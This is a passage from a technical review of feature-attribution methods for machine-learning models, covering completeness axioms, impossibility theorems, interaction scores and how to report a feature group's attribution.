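Gevaert and Saeys call a decomposition minimal if it contains no unnecessary interactions. For linear ways of removing features, they prove that a decomposition is minimal exactly when removing a feature the model doesn't use never changes the output. Baseline and marginal removal have this property, but conditional removal does not. The property holds for every choice of baseline or averaging distribution, and each choice gives its own interaction term.

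Their framework covers occlusion, Shapley values and many other methods that score features by removing them. Integrated gradients doesn't fit this framework because it also uses outputs between the baseline and the input. It still depends just as much on the choice of baseline, and so do the Taylor weights, since a different baseline gives a different list of terms. In 2021, Deng and colleagues included an unbiased choice of baseline among their three principles, but the later version has no principle about the baseline.

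## What completeness settles and what an attribution can mean

In example A, an equal split gives the group 2 and the complement −1. Adding 100 to the first score and subtracting 100 from the second gives 102 and −101, which still sum to the output of 1. These scores also satisfy completeness, which guarantees only that the total is right, with no net loss and none of the double counting that distorts removal scores. For n features, completeness gives one equation for n unknown scores.

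Other axioms reduce this freedom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, combine completeness with a rule they call sensitivity, under which a feature that never affects the output gets zero. These two axioms fix the scores of any model that uses a single feature, because that feature must get the whole change from the baseline. Linearity extends this to sums of single-feature functions. These three axioms do not determine how to divide an interaction among its features.

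### Where axioms collide

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too rigid, and prove that three natural-looking changes lead to contradictions.

The first is to drop the baseline and require the scores to sum to the output itself. If a model always outputs 5, no feature affects the output, so sensitivity gives every feature a score of zero, and the scores can't sum to 5. Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids this contradiction by assigning relevance to biases.

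The second is to give a feature zero whenever small changes to it would leave the output unchanged. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, with a negative baseline. At x₁ = 10, small changes to the input don't affect the output, so every feature would get zero, even though the output is 1 above its baseline value. A complete method therefore has to give nonzero attributions to some features that have no local effect.

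The third concerns symmetry. The usual axiom requires equal scores for interchangeable features only if their values (and baselines) are also equal. A stronger version would require equal scores whatever their values. For example, suppose a model adds 1 for each of two inputs that is at least zero, again with negative baselines. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the other axioms give scores of 1 and 0, while strong symmetry requires ½ each. Giving up strong symmetry seems better here, since the second input added nothing.

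Taimeskhanov and Garreau also prove that complete, sensitive and linear methods all resemble gradient times input, provided they meet a continuity condition. The methods can differ more from gradient times input as the number of features and the model's maximum curvature increase. This constraint is meaningful for a nearly linear model but much weaker for ReLU, because a smooth approximation needs ever greater curvature at the bend as it gets closer to ReLU. The theorem does not resolve the disagreement over example B.

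### Guessing what happens nearby

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a positive score from a complete and linear method doesn't support the inference that increasing the feature would increase the output, although people often read it that way.

A feature's score under a complete method doesn't always show how a small change in that feature would affect the output. Two models with a single feature x illustrate this. For x between 1 and 3, the first outputs x − 2 and the second outputs 2 − x. Between 0 and 1, each output follows a straight line from 0 to its value at x = 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, both models output 0 at both points, so a complete method must give the feature a score of zero in each model. Yet a small increase in x from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

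The general theorem has three conditions:

- **The method** is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- **The feature** can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline distribution puts some weight nearby but outside the range of interest. (A single baseline must lie outside that range.)
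- **The possible models** include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

If someone uses only attribution scores to decide which of two local behaviours a model has, the probabilities of recognising each behaviour correctly sum to at most 1 in the worst case, the same total a coin flip gives. This limit applies to both marginal SHAP and integrated gradients.

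The proof concerns the worst case, and a trained network need not resemble the models in it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

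The models in the proof are sums of single-feature functions, so they contain no interactions and changing λ cannot help. The theorem is a strong reason not to use complete scores to predict the effect of small changes, but it gives no reason to prefer one allocation rule to another.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores, and it would apply even if all complete methods agreed. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that it proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy all of a short list of desirable properties, and hence that methods must disagree.

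One reply is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that standard attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and offers a positive result for grouped attributions. It faults Bilodeau and colleagues for giving only negative results, which is a little unfair because they recommend running the model on many nearby inputs instead. They also extend their theorem to behaviour that depends on several features, so grouping doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

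Another response is to ask what extra information would make an explanation useful. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible models than the prediction alone does. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. The standard is demanding because an explanation can rule out some models without reducing the complexity of the set that remains. It suggests that a developer could make explanations more useful by disclosing how simple or stable the model is, or by giving an explanation that holds for a whole region around the input.

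### Should axioms pick the rule?

Sarpong and Commey argue for using axioms to compare attribution methods. Whether a method is complete is a mathematical fact that holds for every dataset, while benchmarks often disagree about which method is best. One can also use axioms to show that two methods with different names compute the same thing or, when methods do differ, to identify what one gives up by choosing either.

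Choosing the attribution rule before seeing the scores also has a practical benefit, because a company then can't pick the rule that makes a sensitive feature look harmless.

The weakness of an axiomatic approach is that someone still has to pick the axioms. One disputed axiom can determine the choice of method, as with Shapley values and integrated gradients. An axiom must also be relevant to what the user wants to know. Someone deciding whether to delete a word from a sentence has no obvious reason to care whether the method is linear.

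### Should the question pick it?

Bilodeau and colleagues take the opposite approach, recommending that users first define the task precisely and then choose a method that performs it. For a feature group, "what would this phrase do alone?" and "what would change without it?" are different questions with different right answers:

| Question about the group | Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
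| What does it do alone? | Solo effect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| What would change without it? | Solo effect + I | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| What is its share under an equal split? | Solo effect + ½I | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Much of the apparent conflict between λ = 0 and λ = 1 for "good" in example B disappears once we specify what we want the attribution to measure. The equal split measures the average contribution of "good" when features are added in random order, which few readers of a film review want to know.

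Using an attribution to answer a question it doesn't address can cause serious mistakes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result. But a criterion with an effect of 1 on its own and an interaction of −2 with the others has a Shapley value of zero, and dropping it while keeping the others raises the outcome by 1.

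One difficulty with this position is that an exact question may make attribution unnecessary. Running the model twice, with and without a phrase, is enough to see what removing it does. Checking how the output responds to small changes takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

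Some uses, such as itemising an insurance premium, do require shares. They need a complete rule, but completeness doesn't determine λ, so choosing it still means arguing about axioms or about what the customer would accept as fair.

### Leaving the interaction undivided

The third position is to report the interaction separately. In example A, this gives 3 for the group, 0 for the complement and −2 for their interaction. These numbers sum to the output, and a reader can use them to calculate the removal effects or the scores for any fixed λ. The reverse isn't possible, since a group score of 2 could be a solo effect of 2 with no interaction, or a solo effect of 3 plus half of an interaction of −2.

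Archipelago, the method of Tsang and colleagues, merges interacting features. It first computes the four-term difference for every pair of features, once with all other features present and once with them all at the baseline. It scales the two differences by the features' distances from the baseline, squares them, and averages the squares. For a 20-word sentence this takes 422 runs of the model, because pairs share runs. Archipelago then joins overlapping pairs into separate sets and scores each set by its solo effect.

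In practice, interactions may link nearly all the features, so users may have to ignore the weaker ones to keep the sets small. The scores then no longer sum exactly to the change in output. The two contexts can also miss interactions that appear only when some but not all of the other features are present.

Tsang and colleagues support their method with an axiom called Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of separate feature sets, each set's score should be the value of its own function. They argue that contextual decomposition violates this, using the example

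f = ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1.

Here x₁ and x₃ interact with each other but not with x₂. Suppose x₁ = 2, x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so that the two ReLU terms are 4 and 1. The version of contextual decomposition that divides biases in proportion to these terms splits the final bias of 1 into 0.8 and 0.2, which gives {x₁, x₃} a score of 4.8 and {x₂} a score of 1.2. If x₂ rises to 4, both scores become 4.5. The score of {x₁, x₃} changes even though x₂ does not interact with either feature.

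The example doesn't quite fit the axiom, which requires each set's function to be zero somewhere, because ReLU(x₂) + 1 is never below 1. Archipelago's own score for x₂ would also leave out the constant. The criticism of the bias rule is still sound, but it doesn't help decide how to share an interaction, because the two sets in the example don't interact.

**The Shapley–Taylor index.** If pairs are the largest sets that this index scores, each feature gets its solo effect, and the pair i and j gets

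Σ 2 / [d × C(d − 1, |S|)] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features. Here d is the number of features, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| of d − 1 items. With two players, the pair's score is I. In the toy scene classifier, the book gets its 3 points, and each of the three pairs gets ⅔ of a point from the bonus for having a book, a desk and a lamp.

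Tsang and colleagues object that such scores can look wrong. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the words "bad" and "awful" are both negative, but the index gives the pair a positive score. Suppose each word alone contributes −3 and the two together contribute −4. Their interaction is +2, because the second word adds less than it would alone. Archipelago would give the pair −4. Both numbers are correct, and labelling −4 the "joint effect" and +2 the "interaction" would avoid most of the confusion.

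**Directional scores.** Baniecki and colleagues split a feature's score into the score it gets alone and the influence of each of the other features. When there are several other features, each one's influence is its Shapley value in a game whose payoffs are the first feature's scores with different sets of the others present.

The table returns to x₁ + x₁·x₂² with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where the interaction is 18. It compares directional scores based on two attribution methods with integrated Hessians:

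| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Influence of x₂ on the score of x₁ | Influence of x₁ on the score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional, Shapley values | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Directional, integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

All three rows sum to 20, but only the directional scores keep the interaction out of the first two columns. For the same function, the two influences are equal in one row and differ by a factor of two in another, so the direction comes at least partly from the allocation rule. This gives some reason to doubt the claim by Baniecki and colleagues that their framework exposes the inherent direction of an interaction. Adding the two influences removes the direction and recovers the 18.

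**Surprise relative to the data.** In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris define the interaction as whatever remains of the output after subtracting three things: the average output, the effect of the first input averaged over the second, and the effect of the second averaged over the first. For a model that multiplies x and y, this leaves

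(x − average x) × (y − average y) − the covariance of x and y.

Mathematicians call this a Wick product. The covariance is the average of the first part over the data, so the result measures whether x and y are more aligned than usual.

In the earlier data, two features are always equal, with half the cases at 0 and half at 1. The interaction at (1, 1) is now 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0, whereas it was 1 with a baseline of zero. The model has not changed, but the interaction is zero because the features match here as they always do in the data. This suits the purpose of MacLeod and colleagues, which is to notice when a model in use combines its inputs or components in a way that did not occur during supervised testing. It is much less suitable for learning how the model computes a product.

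### Too many interactions

One objection to reporting interactions is that there are too many of them. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and 1,048,555 sets of two or more. That is more scores than anyone could read, and calculating them exactly takes about as many runs of the model. Reporting only pairs shortens the list but again raises the problem of how to divide the larger interactions.

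This objection has little force for a single feature group, because there is only one interaction term between the group and the rest of the input, however long the sentence is. That term gives less detail, since it combines every interaction between a word in the group and a word outside it. It may be near zero even when individual interactions are large, because they can cancel.

### A test with known grammars

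Finding the right interactions is a separate problem. Jumelet and Zuidema tested several methods on small LSTMs that had learned artificial languages perfectly. In the first language, a sequence is valid if its first two symbols match. In the second, it must consist of correctly nested round and square brackets. A network that never makes a mistake must have learned these rules, or something equivalent, so matching symbols should interact strongly.

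The researchers ranked each symbol's interactions and recorded the position of the interaction that the grammar requires. A score of 1 means the required interaction always ranked first, and random rankings score about 0.5. They also tested RoBERTa, a Transformer trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, by checking whether each word interacted strongly with the word it depends on grammatically.

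| Method | Matching symbols, zero baseline | Matching symbols, valid sequences as baselines | Matching symbols, invalid sequences as baselines | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, other bracket type as baseline | English, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.466 | 0.528 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.746 |
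| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.741 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.577 |

The baseline often matters more than the method. Archipelago's score rises from 0.24 to 1.00 when the baselines change from valid to invalid sequences, while the score for integrated Hessians falls. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that these two methods consistently fail, which is true for brackets but too harsh for matching symbols.

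Replacing each bracket with the other type worked almost perfectly for three methods, but choosing that replacement requires knowing the grammar. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining brackets did nearly as well for the two Shapley indices, at 0.989 and 0.991. The zero baseline did poorly on both artificial languages but gave some of the best results on English. Success on a small grammar is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will work for a language model.

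The first language is also an easy test of interaction. Only two symbols matter in it, so a method can pass by finding them without separating their interaction from their individual effects. Removing both symbols measures the interaction and the individual effects together, and it still scored 1.00 with valid sequences as baselines.

### What to report with a group's score

A complete score is the amount of the change from the baseline that a particular rule assigns to the group. By itself, it doesn't measure the effect of the group alone, of removing the group, or of changing it slightly. Sarpong and Commey also warn against interpreting scores as causal effects in the outside world, an error they find in published applied work.

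The score also describes only one trained model. Caraker and colleagues found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets when they retrained models with different random seeds, a problem they trace to correlated features. A word's high score may therefore be due to chance in training.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions:

- **The question:** the model and the output explained; what counts as a feature, and any grouping or changes made for display; and the baseline.
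- **The method:** how it represents absent features; the path it follows or the way it selects sets of features; the axioms it satisfies and violates; and the sampling, random seeds and approximation error.
- **The evidence:** a sanity check, such as randomising the model's weights; measures of faithfulness and stability; and the known failures that could apply.

No item covers the rule that divides interactions. Naming the method and its axioms often identifies the rule for Shapley values or integrated gradients, but not for DeepLIFT, where Rescale and RevealCancel can differ sharply, or for layer-wise relevance propagation, where the rule may change from layer to layer. A study should name the rule for each kind of step, including biases and gate products.

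It should also give the group's solo effect and its removal effect, measured on the whole model with the same baseline, which takes four runs. Any rule that gives each side between none and all of I puts the group's score between these two values. The choice among such rules hardly matters for that group if the values are close, but the reader needs to see both if they are far apart.

The entry for "good" in example B could list a score of 1.5 (equal split, zero baseline), an effect of 3 alone, a removal effect of 0, and an interaction of −3 with the rest of the input.
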